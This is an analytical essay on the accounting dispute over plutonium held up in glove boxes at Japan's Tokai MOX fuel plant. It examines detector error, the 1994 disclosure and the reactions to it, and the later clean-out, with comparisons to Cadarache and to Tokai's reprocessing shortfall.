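Now suppose that an amount L really is missing. The apparent shortfalls scatter around L instead of zero. For 95 per cent of them to exceed the threshold, L must lie another 1.645σ above it:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

This is the smallest loss that inspectors would detect 95 times out of 100 while raising a false alarm 5 times out of 100. Lyman reports that the IAEA once used the same multiplier to calculate the loss it could expect to detect at a plant. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller applied it to the much larger reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, and got 246 kilograms for a yearly inventory.

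The table applies the formula to Tokai's 69 kilograms and assumes that each percentage is one standard deviation of the error in the total. It also gives the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, and the largest holdup for which the detectable loss is 8 kilograms.

| Error | σ on 69 kg | Smallest detectable loss | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Largest holdup that meets the 8 kg goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
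| 5% | 3.5 kg | 11 kg | 75% | 49 kg |
| 10% | 6.9 kg | 23 kg | 31% | 24 kg |
| 15% | 10.4 kg | 34 kg | 19% | 16 kg |

None of the three error figures meets the goal. With an error of 15 per cent, inspectors would miss the loss of a significant quantity about four times out of five. If Lyman's 15 per cent was a range of two standard deviations, σ would be 7.5 per cent and the smallest detectable loss about 17 kilograms, still twice the goal. The table also leaves out errors in weighing and sampling everything that entered and left the plant, so the actual uncertainty was somewhat larger.

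The 3.29σ rule is for predicting how well a measurement will perform. If the reading then matches the books exactly, inspectors can rule out any loss greater than 1.645σ with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is about 6 kilograms for a measurement error of 5 per cent, 11 kilograms for 10 per cent and 17 kilograms for 15 per cent. An exact match would therefore have ruled out the loss of a significant quantity if the error was below about 7 per cent.

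Someone who believed the published error figure of 5 per cent could reasonably have argued that a matching measurement settled the question, but with either of the higher published figures it did not. Lyman concluded that, with GBAS alone, the IAEA could not exclude the diversion of at least one significant quantity at 95 per cent confidence, even if all 69 kilograms was holdup. The 10 per cent estimate from the people who built and tested the system supports his conclusion.

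Inspectors could also improve their chances of detecting a loss by accepting more false alarms. Lyman favours this, because he thinks the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, which an IAEA advisory group set in the 1970s, is too low for material that can destroy a city. But at Tokai, with a measurement error of 15 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss would have meant raising the alarm in about 81 per cent of cases where nothing was missing. With an error of 10 per cent, the figure is 69 per cent. Alarms that frequent would be of little use unless inspectors treated them as a standing reason to open the equipment.

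### Better detectors or less plutonium

The smallest detectable loss is 3.29 × the percentage error × the amount of holdup, so halving the holdup lowers it as much as halving the percentage error does. To meet the 8-kilogram goal with 69 kilograms in the boxes, GBAS would have needed an error of no more than 3.5 per cent, which is very hard to achieve when the powder is in unknown places inside machinery. With the error at 15 per cent, the plant could have met the same goal by keeping the holdup below about 16 kilograms.

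The designers' original allowance of about 25 kilograms looks sensible, because at an error of 10 per cent the smallest detectable loss from that amount is just over 8 kilograms. The instrument was about good enough for the plant PNC had planned, but the plant then collected nearly three times as much plutonium as the designers had allowed for.

In 1993, Menlove and colleagues expected GBAS to resolve the accounting problem. They wrote that IAEA inspectors could now treat the holdup as verified inventory. Each glove box would get an identification number, like a container in storage, and inspectors would include the boxes in their monthly measurements. The team thought this would remove a large source of uncertainty from the inventory.

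At an error of 5 per cent, that expectation holds as long as the holdup stays below about 49 kilograms. If the plutonium built up steadily, the plant passed that amount around the end of 1992, so the expectation was already doubtful when the paper appeared, even using the paper's own figure. Numbering a glove box makes it easier to list, but doesn't make the powder inside easier to measure.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

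GBAS measured 17 boxes, but all the figures so far treat the 69 kilograms as a single quantity with a single error. If the errors in different boxes are independent, some measurements will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel.

The Christian Science Monitor's figures, 43 kilograms in three boxes and 29 in the other fourteen, make it possible to see how much this helps. With an error of 15 per cent, σ is about 2.15 kilograms for each heavily loaded box and 0.31 for each of the others. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

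√(3 × 2.15² + 14 × 0.31²) = 3.9 kilograms

The smallest detectable loss is then 3.29 × 3.9, or about 13 kilograms. If every box is wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, so σ is 15 per cent of the full 72 kilograms and the smallest detectable loss rises to about 35 kilograms.

Even in the favourable case, the measurement misses the goal. Most of the plutonium was in three boxes, so in effect only three large errors could be averaged. If the same 72 kilograms had been spread evenly over 17 boxes and the errors were independent, the detectable loss would have fallen to about 9 kilograms.

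The errors are probably partly independent and partly shared between boxes. The position of the crust differs from box to box, so the errors it causes are largely independent. A mistake in the reference material or in the declared isotopic mix affects every box in the same way. If the shared error is 10 per cent and combines with the independent error to give 15 per cent, the smallest detectable loss is about 26 kilograms.

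Measuring again every month does not remove a bias that every measurement shares. Suppose that 12.5 kilograms of plutonium a year fail to come out of the line, and the operator records all of it as holdup. If the detectors read 15 per cent too low, they will show holdup growing by 10.6 kilograms a year. If the detectors are accurate and someone takes 1.9 kilograms a year, they will show the same growth. In the second case, about 10 kilograms would be gone after five and a half years, and the measurements would still fit the explanation that the detectors read low and nothing was taken.

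The monthly GBAS measurements gave reasonable protection against abrupt diversion from the glove boxes, but little against small amounts taken over several years. The holdup grew by about a kilogram a month, and a bias that affects one month's reading will usually affect the next. If someone had scraped 8 kilograms out of one of the three heavily loaded boxes between two inspections, its reading would have fallen by more than half.

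### Seals, cameras and exit monitors

Besides measuring the plutonium, inspectors used seals and cameras to check whether anyone had removed it. An official could reasonably argue that a wide margin of error in measuring the glove boxes' contents doesn't matter much if nobody could have carried the material out.

The neutron counters added to this surveillance. Menlove and colleagues left the detector in the capsule counter unshielded so that it also responded to plutonium moving around the room. Inspectors could check part of what the cameras showed against its continuous record. They sealed the detector heads and electronics cabinets, and the cables between them ran in plain view so that tampering would be obvious. At the waste exit, the drum counter used a tiny californium source to test how strongly a drum's contents absorbed neutrons. The test made the measurement more accurate and could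 also reveal shielding placed inside to hide plutonium.

A later experiment at the conversion plant gives an idea of how sensitive surveillance can be. From June 1998 to July 1999, renovation work left no room beside the glove boxes for the large GBAS slabs. Nakamura and colleagues measured the holdup with GBAS just before the work began, then mounted small neutron detectors above and below three boxes and left them running under inspectors' seals. These detectors could show that the amount of plutonium in a box had changed, but not how much the box contained.

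To test the system, the team placed a sample with 126 grams of plutonium at different points in the boxes and calculated the smallest change that would stand out from normal fluctuations by three standard deviations. That change was between 8 and 90 grams, depending on the box and the position. A loss of 8 kilograms is about 90 times the top of that range. The system recorded no marked fall in more than a year, and the team concluded that nobody had taken plutonium out of the three boxes.

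This strongly supports surveillance, but the conditions were much easier than at the fuel plant before 1994. The three boxes were idle, and their plutonium content was supposed to stay constant. In a line operating at full capacity, 3 or 4 kilograms of plutonium would pass through on an average day, so a sensitive neutron monitor would register changes all the time. Inspectors would have to use the operator's records to separate legitimate movements from others.

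The readings also drifted. In two of the boxes the neutron counts rose by 5 to 8 per cent over about ten and a half months, mainly because the plutonium was slowly producing americium. In the third, the count in the upper detector rose by 32 per cent in just over a year. Nakamura and colleagues attributed most of this to the powder absorbing moisture. They could explain the drift, but a rise of that size could mask a slow removal of plutonium. The 1.9 kilograms a year in the earlier example of slow theft comes to about 37 grams a week, which is within the range of the smallest changes the monitors could detect.

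Exit monitors are most convincing as evidence against theft by a staff member, because the thief does not control them. But the IAEA also has to consider that the state or the operator might have diverted the material, and the operator controls the doors. The monitors count as independent evidence against this if inspectors seal and check them and if they cover every route out of the building. They also have to work without important gaps for the whole period, which at Tokai was more than five years.

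The seals, cameras and counters make it unlikely that anyone removed a significant quantity. They are probably better evidence of this than GBAS, whose error was too large to show much either way. But they cannot verify the inventory, because they provide no figure for the plutonium in the boxes. If a camera failed for a week in 1991, the missing footage could not be recovered later, but the powder was still there in 1994, and inspectors could check its weight if PNC opened the glove boxes, as the IAEA wanted.

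## The disclosure of May 1994 and the dispute over what it meant

According to Lyman, the IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, take out the plutonium and measure it by destructive analysis, but PNC "balked". The disagreement stayed private until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute (NCI), a non-proliferation group in Washington, publicised the build-up.

The account of the refusal depends on Lyman, who worked for NCI by 1998 and so was not a neutral witness. In May 1994 an official of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which oversaw the country's nuclear programmes, told reporters that PNC had already begun replacing some of the plant's 17 boxes with improved ones. Nuclear Monitor quoted him as putting the cost at tens of millions of dollars a box, which looks too high given that the whole programme later cost $100 million. PNC may have preferred to replace the boxes at its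 own pace instead of stopping production on the IAEA's terms. PNC (1998) opened its formal reply to a conference paper by Lyman with the statement that full acceptance of international safeguards was essential to Japan's plutonium policy. It could have held that view and still argued with inspectors about cutting up its equipment.

### Who knew, and when

| Date | What happened | Who learned of the build-up |
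|---|---|---|
| From late 1988 | Powder starts to collect in the new plant | PNC, Japanese officials and IAEA inspectors |
| 1990 | GBAS comes into use; an inspection finds about 20 kg | Los Alamos, which helped to develop the detectors |
| 1991 | Engineers from PNC and Los Alamos describe their holdup measurements at a conference | Safeguards specialists |
| April 1994 | IAEA inspectors verify the holdup during a routine monthly visit | Nobody new |
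| 4 May 1994 | NCI writes to Warren Christopher, the US Secretary of State | The State Department, if it did not know already |
| 9 May 1994 | NCI releases its letter | The public |

Los Alamos is a US Department of Energy laboratory, so one part of the American government had been helping to measure the plutonium for about four years when NCI alerted another part.

The IAEA seems to have asked for the clean-out late in this period. NCI wrote on 4 May that the agency had "recently" told Japan a clean-out was necessary, because the holdup exceeded the agency's limits for effective safeguards. *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (INFCIRC/452, 1994), an IAEA circular containing a North Korean statement on the affair, quotes the letter at length. So although Japan and the agency had consulted for years, the standoff over opening the boxes may have lasted only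 months.

The quoted passages give no figure for the agency's limit. But even on the most optimistic estimate of the detectors' error, the holdup had been too large since about the end of 1992, so inspectors had grounds to demand a clean-out well before spring 1994.

### The Nuclear Control Institute's letter

NCI's director told Christopher that about 70 kilograms of plutonium was "unaccounted for" at the plant. He called this an "astounding figure", equal to about nine significant quantities and to 10 per cent of the plutonium the plant processed in a year.

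The letter's first comparison is right, since 70 kilograms divided by 8 is 8.75. A reader could easily have taken the second to mean that a tenth of the plutonium went astray, but the 70 kilograms had built up over about five and a half years. The comparison implies that the plant processed about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, well below the 1 to 1.5 tonnes it could have handled at full capacity. Even at that rate, it would have processed nearly 4 tonnes over the whole period, and less than 2 per cent of it would have stayed in the boxes.

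In the letter, NCI mainly argued that the IAEA could not conclude, with the confidence its own rules required, that nobody had diverted one or more significant quantities, because the plant's detectors gave uncertain measurements and the amount of plutonium stuck in the equipment was very large. This argument did not depend on anyone having stolen plutonium, and it was sound at a measurement error of 10 or 15 per cent.

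NCI then made the broader claim that IAEA safeguards "really cannot detect skilful diversions from plutonium processing plants". The Tokai case supports this for small removals over several years, but it is weaker evidence about a sudden removal. The letter's argument about measurement error also does not address the seals and cameras.

NCI asked Washington to seek the plant's closure. The Christian Science Monitor reported that NCI wanted the plant shut until PNC had cleaned out the equipment and established the exact quantity of plutonium. The Independent quoted NCI as saying that the plant should not run "until the integrity of safeguards is restored". The Monitor said the United States had a stake in the matter because Tokai processed American spent fuel. It presumably meant fuel of American origin that Japanese reactors had used, which was processed in Tokai's reprocessing plant.

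NCI also wrote in the letter that the IAEA could not be more lenient with one party than with another under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Readers in May 1994 would have thought of North Korea.

Nuclear Monitor reported that NCI had obtained its information from the IAEA, but did not say whether the agency had released it officially. The Russian news agency Itar-Tass instead attributed to The Japan Times a claim that the IAEA would never have known about the plutonium without a tip from NCI. That claim cannot be right, because NCI's own letter describes what the IAEA had already told Japan.

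### Japan's answer and the IAEA's

Japan replied on 10 May. "This plutonium is not 'missing' at all," said Terusuke Terada, the Foreign Ministry's press secretary. "It is there."

Yukiya Amano, who then directed the ministry's science and nuclear energy division and later became head of the IAEA, told The Christian Science Monitor, "We didn't hide anything." He said that Japan had told the IAEA all the facts and would give the agency a plan for reducing the holdup by the end of May.

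Terada's answer was probably correct about where the plutonium was, but it went further than the detectors could support on how much was there. Officials half acknowledged this when they told the newspaper that engineers would "theoretically" be able to account for all the plutonium once they had dismantled and cleaned every box. Until then, Japan was asking other countries to accept an estimate.

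Japan had informed the inspectors about the plutonium, as its international obligations required, but not its own public. One official told the newspaper that the matter had not seemed "suitable for announcement". According to a Mainichi Shimbun account quoted by North Korea, an Associated Press correspondent who toured the plant in May got no clear explanation of why the plutonium had stayed secret for six years.

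The IAEA responded with a press release, which North Korea paraphrased in order to attack it. According to that paraphrase, the agency said it already knew about the holdup and that the plutonium remained under its safeguards. North Korea had little reason to invent this, because it contradicted North Korea's claim that the agency had not known. The statement is also consistent with the agency's earlier request that PNC open the boxes. Inspectors could believe the plutonium was inside and still want the boxes opened, because they had no other way to confirm the amount. But if the press release left out that request, it would have sounded more confident than the agency had been in private.

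### What Japanese critics asked for

Jinzaburo Takagi, a nuclear physicist who headed the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, opposed Japan's plutonium programme but told The Christian Science Monitor that the plutonium held up at Tokai was "probably not a case of diversion". He worried that if the IAEA could not determine exactly where the plutonium was, other countries might think Japan had diverted it.

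He was harsher about the controls. In Nuclear Monitor he called the discrepancy so big "that we have to doubt Japan's nuclear controls", and he asked why Japan could get away with it when North Korea was under attack over smaller amounts. The two positions are consistent, because someone who thinks theft unlikely can still want an inventory that would reveal it.

Japanese newspapers also took up the technical argument. The Mainichi Shimbun reported on 10 May that the detectors had an error of 5 to 10 per cent and that, with 70 kilograms in the boxes, they could hardly detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. That claim was fair if the error was 10 per cent, but too pessimistic if it was 5. Nuclear Monitor gave the official margin as 10 per cent and added that some engineers thought it could be as high as 15. The 15 per cent figure that Lyman later gave was therefore already circulating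 in 1994, among engineers as well as campaigners.

Lyman (1998) later made the demand for proof more general, arguing in *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*, a paper for NCI, that safeguards should reassure concerned members of the public as well as governments and international bodies, which requires operators to answer questions about how well the safeguards work. By then, after several embarrassing incidents at Japanese nuclear sites, PNC had accepted in principle that it needed to be more open.

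### Whether the plutonium was in the books

The two sides' descriptions of the plutonium imply different bookkeeping. PNC had either included the measured holdup in its closing inventories or left it out, in which case the plutonium appeared as material unaccounted for (MUF).

Lyman wrote in 2005 that the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994 and that PNC later reduced it to less than 10. In his 1998 paper, he had described the same work as reducing the "holdup inventory" from about 70 kilograms to less than 10. He seems to have used both terms for the plutonium stuck in the boxes, so his use of "MUF" is weak evidence of how PNC's ledgers recorded it. NCI's letter also described the plutonium both as held up in the equipment and as unaccounted for.

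Japanese officials gave separate figures for groups of glove boxes, with 43 kilograms in three boxes and 29 in the rest. These figures must have come from detectors, because MUF is a single number for a whole accounting area and can't be divided among boxes. PNC therefore had measured values that it could have entered in its accounts.

There is some evidence that it had not done so. Nuclear Monitor reported that officials did not include the discrepancy in their records of the plant's total plutonium until NCI raised the question. The article was second-hand and named the wrong plant, but it was specific on this point. A later case shows that such an omission was possible in Japan. According to CNIC, most of the MUF in the country's 2004 plutonium accounts came from material that had stuck to equipment in glove boxes during fuel fabrication. Once suitable instruments were available, Japan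 agreed with the IAEA to measure this material and add it to the accounts for the new period. The plutonium had been in the boxes all along but not in the inventory, so it appeared as an increase in stock.

Other evidence suggests that PNC had entered the holdup in its accounts. In 1993 the team that built the detectors wrote that IAEA inspectors could now treat the holdup as verified inventory, and the agency's press release evidently described the plutonium as under safeguards. Neither statement proves this, because inspectors can verify an amount that the operator keeps in a separate record, and safeguards apply to everything in a declared plant, including material left out of the accounts.

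The published accounts do not settle the matter. The IAEA put its detailed findings for 1994 in its annual safeguards implementation report. A British minister told Parliament in July 1995 that this report was confidential to the agency's Board of Governors and that the public annual report contained only a summary (Hansard 1995). The explanation that fits most of the evidence, though it is still a guess, is that PNC measured the holdup and showed the results to inspectors but left it out of the plant's total stock until May 1994. PNC's balances for the next two years could test this. If the plutonium had never been in the inventory, recovering about 60 kilograms would have appeared as a sudden gain of that size, whereas recovering plutonium already in the books would have changed the total only by the measurement error.

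Inspectors depended on the same detectors either way, so the choice did not change what they could rule out. But it affected how visible the problem was, because someone would have had to explain a growing MUF every year.

### North Korea's complaint

North Korea issued its statement on 3 June 1994, through a spokesman for its General Department of Atomic Energy. The IAEA was then pressing North Korea over plutonium it suspected the country had secretly separated, and North Korea left the agency later that month. On 13 July the agency sent the statement to all its member states at the request of North Korea's mission.

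The spokesman accused the agency of "partiality" and "double standards" for pursuing a tiny amount of North Korean plutonium while defending what he called a formidable amount of undeclared plutonium in Japan. The word "undeclared" was false, regardless of how PNC had recorded the holdup. Plutonium is undeclared if the state never reported it, and this plutonium had entered the plant as powder that PNC reported and inspectors checked. Even if all of it was later counted as MUF, that was possible only because the accounts had recorded its arrival.

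North Korea supported the claim with press extracts, several of them badly garbled. The IAEA circular attributes to The Christian Science Monitor of 11 May a passage about plutonium that was in a "nuclear reactor" and had not been reported to the agency, but the newspaper's article of that date describes a processing plant and years of consultation with the agency. Another extract gives Takagi's remark that other countries might suspect Japan, but omits his name and the first half of his sentence, in which he said that diversion was improbable.

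Some of the other errors probably began as misunderstandings. Itar-Tass reported PNC as saying that inspectors discovered the plutonium in April, which looks like a confused account of their routine check that month. The 70 kilograms was the total for all 17 boxes and was still inside them, but the Italian newspaper Il Manifesto reported that it had come out of only three, implying that the other 14 held more.

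North Korea's statement quoted NCI's letter and the Mainichi Shimbun on measurement error, and the argument in those quotations was largely correct. North Korea's reasons for repeating the argument did not affect whether the detectors could find a missing 8 kilograms.

But North Korea went from uncertainty about the amount to a claim about Japan's intentions, asserting that a Japanese nuclear armaments programme had reached a "danger line". Its only evidence was the holdup and Japan's technical ability. A year later Skolnikoff, Suzuki and Oye (1995), in *International Responses to Japanese Plutonium Programs*, found no evidence that Japan had developed its plutonium programmes to make building nuclear weapons easier. They described the country as meticulous in observing safeguards, but added that nobody had yet demonstrated that safeguards worked where plutonium was used on a large scale.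 PNC paid for part of their study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so their favourable findings call for some caution, while their doubt about large-scale safeguards carries more weight.

The charge of a double standard deserves more attention than the charge of concealment, because NCI and Takagi raised it too. Amano answered that Japan's facilities were under safeguards and North Korea's were not. This was too sweeping, since North Korea had accepted IAEA safeguards in 1992, but the two cases differed in the way that matters most to an inspector. At Tokai the IAEA knew which boxes held the plutonium and measured them every month. In North Korea it suspected that the country's declaration was incomplete, and the government had refused it access to two sites where it hoped to check this.

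Still, the IAEA had also met resistance at Tokai when it asked for the one step that would have established the amount, and it did not make the dispute public. Lyman saw this as a general weakness. He argued that the agency was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations of safeguards agreements, so operators and inspectors could remain deadlocked for years. In his account, PNC agreed to stop the plant and recover the plutonium only after NCI publicized the discrepancy.

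## The clean-out of 1994–1996 and what it left unresolved

In November 1996, two and a half years after the disclosure, PNC announced that less than 10 kilograms of plutonium remained, down from about 69. The clean-out had cost about $100 million. Lyman contrasted the time it took with the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms within a month. The work removed most of the plutonium that the detectors had measured badly, but the main accounts do not give the weight PNC recovered. The site also had a large stock of impure scrap that was even harder to measure than the powder in the glove boxes.

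### Emptying and replacing the glove boxes

According to Lyman, PNC agreed to stop production, recover the stuck plutonium, install equipment that would trap less powder, and add better detectors for any powder that still collected. The $100 million paid for removing and cleaning the old glove boxes and installing new ones. If PNC recovered about 60 kilograms, that comes to roughly $1.7 million a kilogram, although part of the money bought new production equipment.

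According to the operator's engineers, staff generally recovered what powder they could through the gloves first, because material accounting required it, and then dismantled the box. Uematsu and colleagues report that the operator began replacing eight of the pellet-fabrication boxes in 1996 and dismantled the old ones between 1996 and 2000. So dismantling had only recently begun when PNC made its announcement, and most of the reduction probably came from hand cleaning.

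The condition of the old boxes supports this. None still held more than about 1 kilogram of MOX powder, which contains 200 to 300 grams of plutonium at a plutonium content of 20 to 30 per cent. In 1994 the three worst boxes had averaged about 14 kilograms of plutonium each. If they were among the eight, hand cleaning had removed about 98 per cent of it. The half-yearly cleanings had never removed close to that share, probably because staff had only a few days before they had to restart the line.

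Recovering the last few hundred grams was slow and produced a lot of waste. In 1996 the operator installed a sealed chamber in the plant's basement, 10 metres long and 5 metres wide and high, and kept the air pressure inside below that of the surrounding rooms. Workers closed off the tube joining a glove box to the line, fitted castors under the box, pushed it to a hatch and lowered it to the basement. Other workers then cut it up in the chamber with plasma torches and saws. Dismantling one box took 50 to 100 working days, depending mainly on how much powder it still held, and produced about 170 drums of radioactive waste. At that rate, eight boxes would have filled about 1,360 drums.

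*Experiences of Remote Operated Dismantling of Glove-Box* (Okada, Kashiro and colleagues, 2005) explains why dismantling the boxes was so slow. Anyone cutting up a contaminated box wore a mask or suit with its own air supply, several layers of overalls, five to seven layers of rubber gloves, and leather gloves on top. The operator limited each worker to one or two hours a day in this clothing. About two people worked on the cutting at a time, with at least eleven assistants who mainly cleaned contamination off their suits. An experienced team took 30 days to dismantle a box from the milling stage, and a team of beginners took 64 days to dismantle one from the grinding stage. Okada and colleagues compared the rails and steel pillars inside one box to a jungle gym. These obstructions also help to explain why powder had been so hard to clean out while the machines were running.

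Neither Lyman nor Uematsu and colleagues give later holdup figures that would show how well the powder-recovery system in the replacement boxes worked. Lyman also does not name the improved detectors, though Super GBAS is the obvious candidate.

### What "less than 10 kilograms" meant

PNC's figure of "less than 10" kg could mean 9 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) made this point in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* and called the result a partial resolution. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining plutonium was measured holdup or material unaccounted for (MUF).

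If the 10 kilograms in the boxes was holdup, inspectors could measure it with an error of 15 per cent, or 1.5 kilograms. The smallest loss they could reliably detect would then have been about 5 kilograms. Holdup would no longer have kept the agency from meeting its 8-kilogram goal, even though the boxes still contained more than 8 kilograms.

If the figure was MUF, it is more worrying, because up to 10 kilograms would have remained unexplained after staff had recovered or measured everything they could find. The clean-out would then have reduced the unexplained amount without ruling out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

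Kuperman and colleagues described the result as a reduction in MUF, and Lyman had used both terms, MUF and holdup. But Kuperman and colleagues also cite a trade-journal article of 4 November 1996 whose headline gives the figure as the plant's holdup inventory. So PNC probably meant plutonium still in the equipment, which it had measured there. That makes the objection about 8 kilograms much less serious.

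### Whether the detectors had been right

Recovering the powder gave PNC a chance to test GBAS directly. The plutonium recovered, plus whatever stayed behind, should have matched the amount the detectors measured beforehand. Comparing the two figures would have tested the calibration, the assumed isotopic mix and the allowance for powder in awkward places together.

Lyman, Kuperman and colleagues, and Uematsu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. PNC and the IAEA very likely made one, because the agency had asked for the clean-out so that it could check the plutonium by destructive analysis. If so, the result may be in the agency's confidential inspection records.

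Without that result, outsiders cannot tell how accurate GBAS was. The published estimates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent all date from before the clean-out or rest on measurements made before it. Knowing which was right would also show how far to trust the same kind of detector at another plant.

A comparison would also have helped to show whether any plutonium had left the building. In an invented example, GBAS measures the holdup at 69 kilograms, but staff recover 54 and measure another 7 still in the equipment, for a total of 61. Accountants would then use the records of everything weighed in and out since the plant opened to calculate how much should have stayed in the boxes. A result of 61 kilograms would mean the detectors had read too high, and a result of 69 would mean 8 kilograms were missing.

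But the records also contain errors. NCI's figures imply that the plant had processed nearly 4 tonnes of plutonium by 1994. If the scales or samples had always been off by 0.2 per cent in the same direction, the error would have reached about 8 kilograms. So opening every box could have tested GBAS well, but it could not have ruled out a loss of 8 kilograms over the plant's whole history unless the other measurements were very accurate.

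The announcement makes a large theft very unlikely, though hardly anyone had seriously claimed that most of the plutonium was gone. If the holdup fell from about 69 kilograms to less than 10, then roughly 60 kilograms came out of the boxes in a form that staff could weigh. The announcement is much weaker evidence against a loss of 8 kilograms, because the starting figure could have been wrong by about that much.

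Engineers have published this kind of comparison for at least one other glove box. *Measurement of the plutonium hold-up in glove box before dismantling* reports good agreement between measurements made from outside the box and later measurements of the waste. This comparison is a weaker test than the one available at Tokai, because plutonium spread through scrap metal and gloves is harder to measure than powder in a can.

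### The underestimate at Cadarache

Dismantling a MOX plant in Cadarache, in southern France, showed that the estimate of its holdup had been far too low. Cogema, and later its successor Areva, operated the plant from 1961 to 2004, and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, applied safeguards there. According to Kuperman and colleagues, when the plant closed Areva estimated that its glove boxes held about 8 kilograms of plutonium. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission projected that the total might reach 39. The French Nuclear Safety Authority ordered the work to stop.

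The projected total was nearly five times the estimate. Kuperman and colleagues wrote that Areva was wrong by almost five significant quantities, but the difference between 39 and 8 kilograms is 31 kilograms, or just under four significant quantities.

Years earlier, Euratom had reported "an unacceptable amount" of MUF at the plant for 2002 and high values again for 2003. The discrepancies were attributed to differences between the inspectors' and the operator's measurements and to poorly defined old material. A trade journal reported in September 2004 that Euratom had accepted this explanation. The published accounts do not establish whether the powder in the glove boxes caused the 2002 discrepancy, but the boxes held at least 14 kilograms more than Areva's estimate when inspectors closed their inquiry.

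At Cadarache, 39 kilograms of plutonium built up over 43 years, less than 1 kilogram a year, compared with 12.5 at Tokai. An amount that small can easily fall within the measurement error of an annual balance, so only the running total over many years would have revealed it. The plutonium had stayed in the plant, but until workers opened the boxes, the accounts would have looked the same if someone had taken it.

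Cadarache shows that an operator can be wrong by several bombs' worth of plutonium until it weighs what comes out, which is why the missing comparison at Tokai matters. That is not evidence that GBAS was equally wrong, however. Kuperman and colleagues do not explain how Areva arrived at 8 kilograms, so the French estimate may not have been based on comparable measurements. The gamma-ray check at Tokai would also almost certainly have revealed an error as large as the French one.

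### The impure scrap

The clean-out dealt with powder in glove boxes, but decades of MOX research and production at Tokai had also left scrap, much of it mixed with impurities. Press reports in the mid-1990s estimated that the scrap contained 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, up to twice the amount that had caused the 1994 dispute. In his 1998 paper, Lyman called the scrap "the potentially greater problem".

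Scrap is hard to measure, even in containers, because it can contain moisture or other light elements, which make it produce many more single neutrons than clean oxide does.

Los Alamos developed the Plutonium Scrap Multiplicity Counter for this purpose. It counts how often neutrons arrive in threes as well as in pairs. Analysts use the rates of single neutrons, pairs and triples to solve for three unknowns: the mass of plutonium, the share of neutrons that come from alpha particles, and how much the material amplifies its own signal. This works well for clean scrap. In very impure scrap, unrelated neutrons arrive so fast that many arrive together by chance, which makes the genuine triples hard to pick out.

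Lyman put the counter's error for heavily contaminated scrap at 10 to 50 per cent. The IAEA's international standard for scrap was 4 per cent. The table applies these figures to 150 kilograms of plutonium. As with the glove boxes, the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 times the standard error.

| Error | Standard error on 150 kg | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| 10% | 15 kg | 49 kg |
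| 50% | 75 kg | 247 kg |

Lyman used the 10 per cent case and concluded that a loss would have to exceed six significant quantities to be detected. At 50 per cent, the smallest detectable loss is larger than the entire stock. Even measuring the scrap to the international standard would have fallen far short of the 8-kilogram goal.

These figures assume that the counter is wrong by the same percentage, in the same direction, for every container. If the errors were independent, and the 150 kilograms were divided equally among 100 drums, a 10 per cent error on each would produce a standard error of only 1.5 kilograms on the total and a smallest detectable loss of about 5 kilograms. Random counting errors cancel in this way, but errors caused by impurities probably cancel much less, because drums from the same process tend to contain the same impurities. For scrap measured to 10 per cent, Lyman's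 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, but most of the scrap may have been harder to measure than that.

Drums are easier to monitor than glove boxes because inspectors can count them, seal them and watch the room with cameras. But a seal is little help if inspectors did not know how much plutonium the drum held when they sealed it.

The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically. Dissolving it and separating out the plutonium would give a uniform material suitable for destructive analysis. PNC had long-range plans for a plant to do this. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would gradually homogenise its uneven scrap so that inspectors could verify it better. This was a more modest aim than purification. Homogenised scrap can be sampled, but it still contains impurities and would remain difficult to measure with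 neutron counters.

Lyman looked for the programme's results in 2005 and found no public information about them. The only related item was in the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2000, which briefly mentioned seals and surveillance for MOX scrap stored at another Japanese facility. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues reported no new information about the results.

*Experiences in Dismantlement of Gloveboxes for Wet Recovery and Other Use* (Kitamura, Hirano and colleagues, 2023) describes taking apart glove boxes in an older fuel plant at Tokai, where staff had once recovered plutonium and uranium from scrap by a wet chemical process. The operator chose these boxes to go first and had removed them by 2023, which suggests that it no longer planned to purify a large amount of scrap there.

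The operator now seems more concerned with storing old material safely. JAEA's short article *プルトニウムの安全な長期保管に向けて* ("Towards the safe long-term storage of plutonium", 2023) explains that its two older fuel plants kept nuclear material in steel containers wrapped in PVC bags. The plastic degrades and gives off chlorine, which corrodes the steel, and a torn bag had once led to a contamination accident. JAEA is moving the material into sealed metal canisters and gathering them in the newest plant, where the powder built up before 1994. The article does not mention the 1998 programme, so it is unclear whether any remaining scrap that goes into the canisters is homogenised first.

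### The other shortfall, at the reprocessing plant

In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. This gap was separate from the one at the fuel plant, and cleaning glove boxes could not have closed it.

Canisters of powder arrive at a fuel plant with a measured plutonium content, but nobody can weigh the plutonium in spent fuel before dissolving it. The reactor operator estimates it by calculating how much the fuel should have produced in the reactor. The 206 kilograms were the difference between these estimates and what the reprocessing plant measured after dissolving the fuel. According to The Japan Times, the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, so the gap was about 3 per cent.

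A few months later the science ministry revised the figure:

206 − 106 − 29 − 12 = 59 kilograms

It said 106 kilograms had gone into high-level liquid waste, 29 kilograms had decayed during storage, and another 12 kilograms were probably in the discarded metal tubes that had held the fuel. The ministry blamed the original figure on a calculation error, ruled out any removal of plutonium from the site, and said the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

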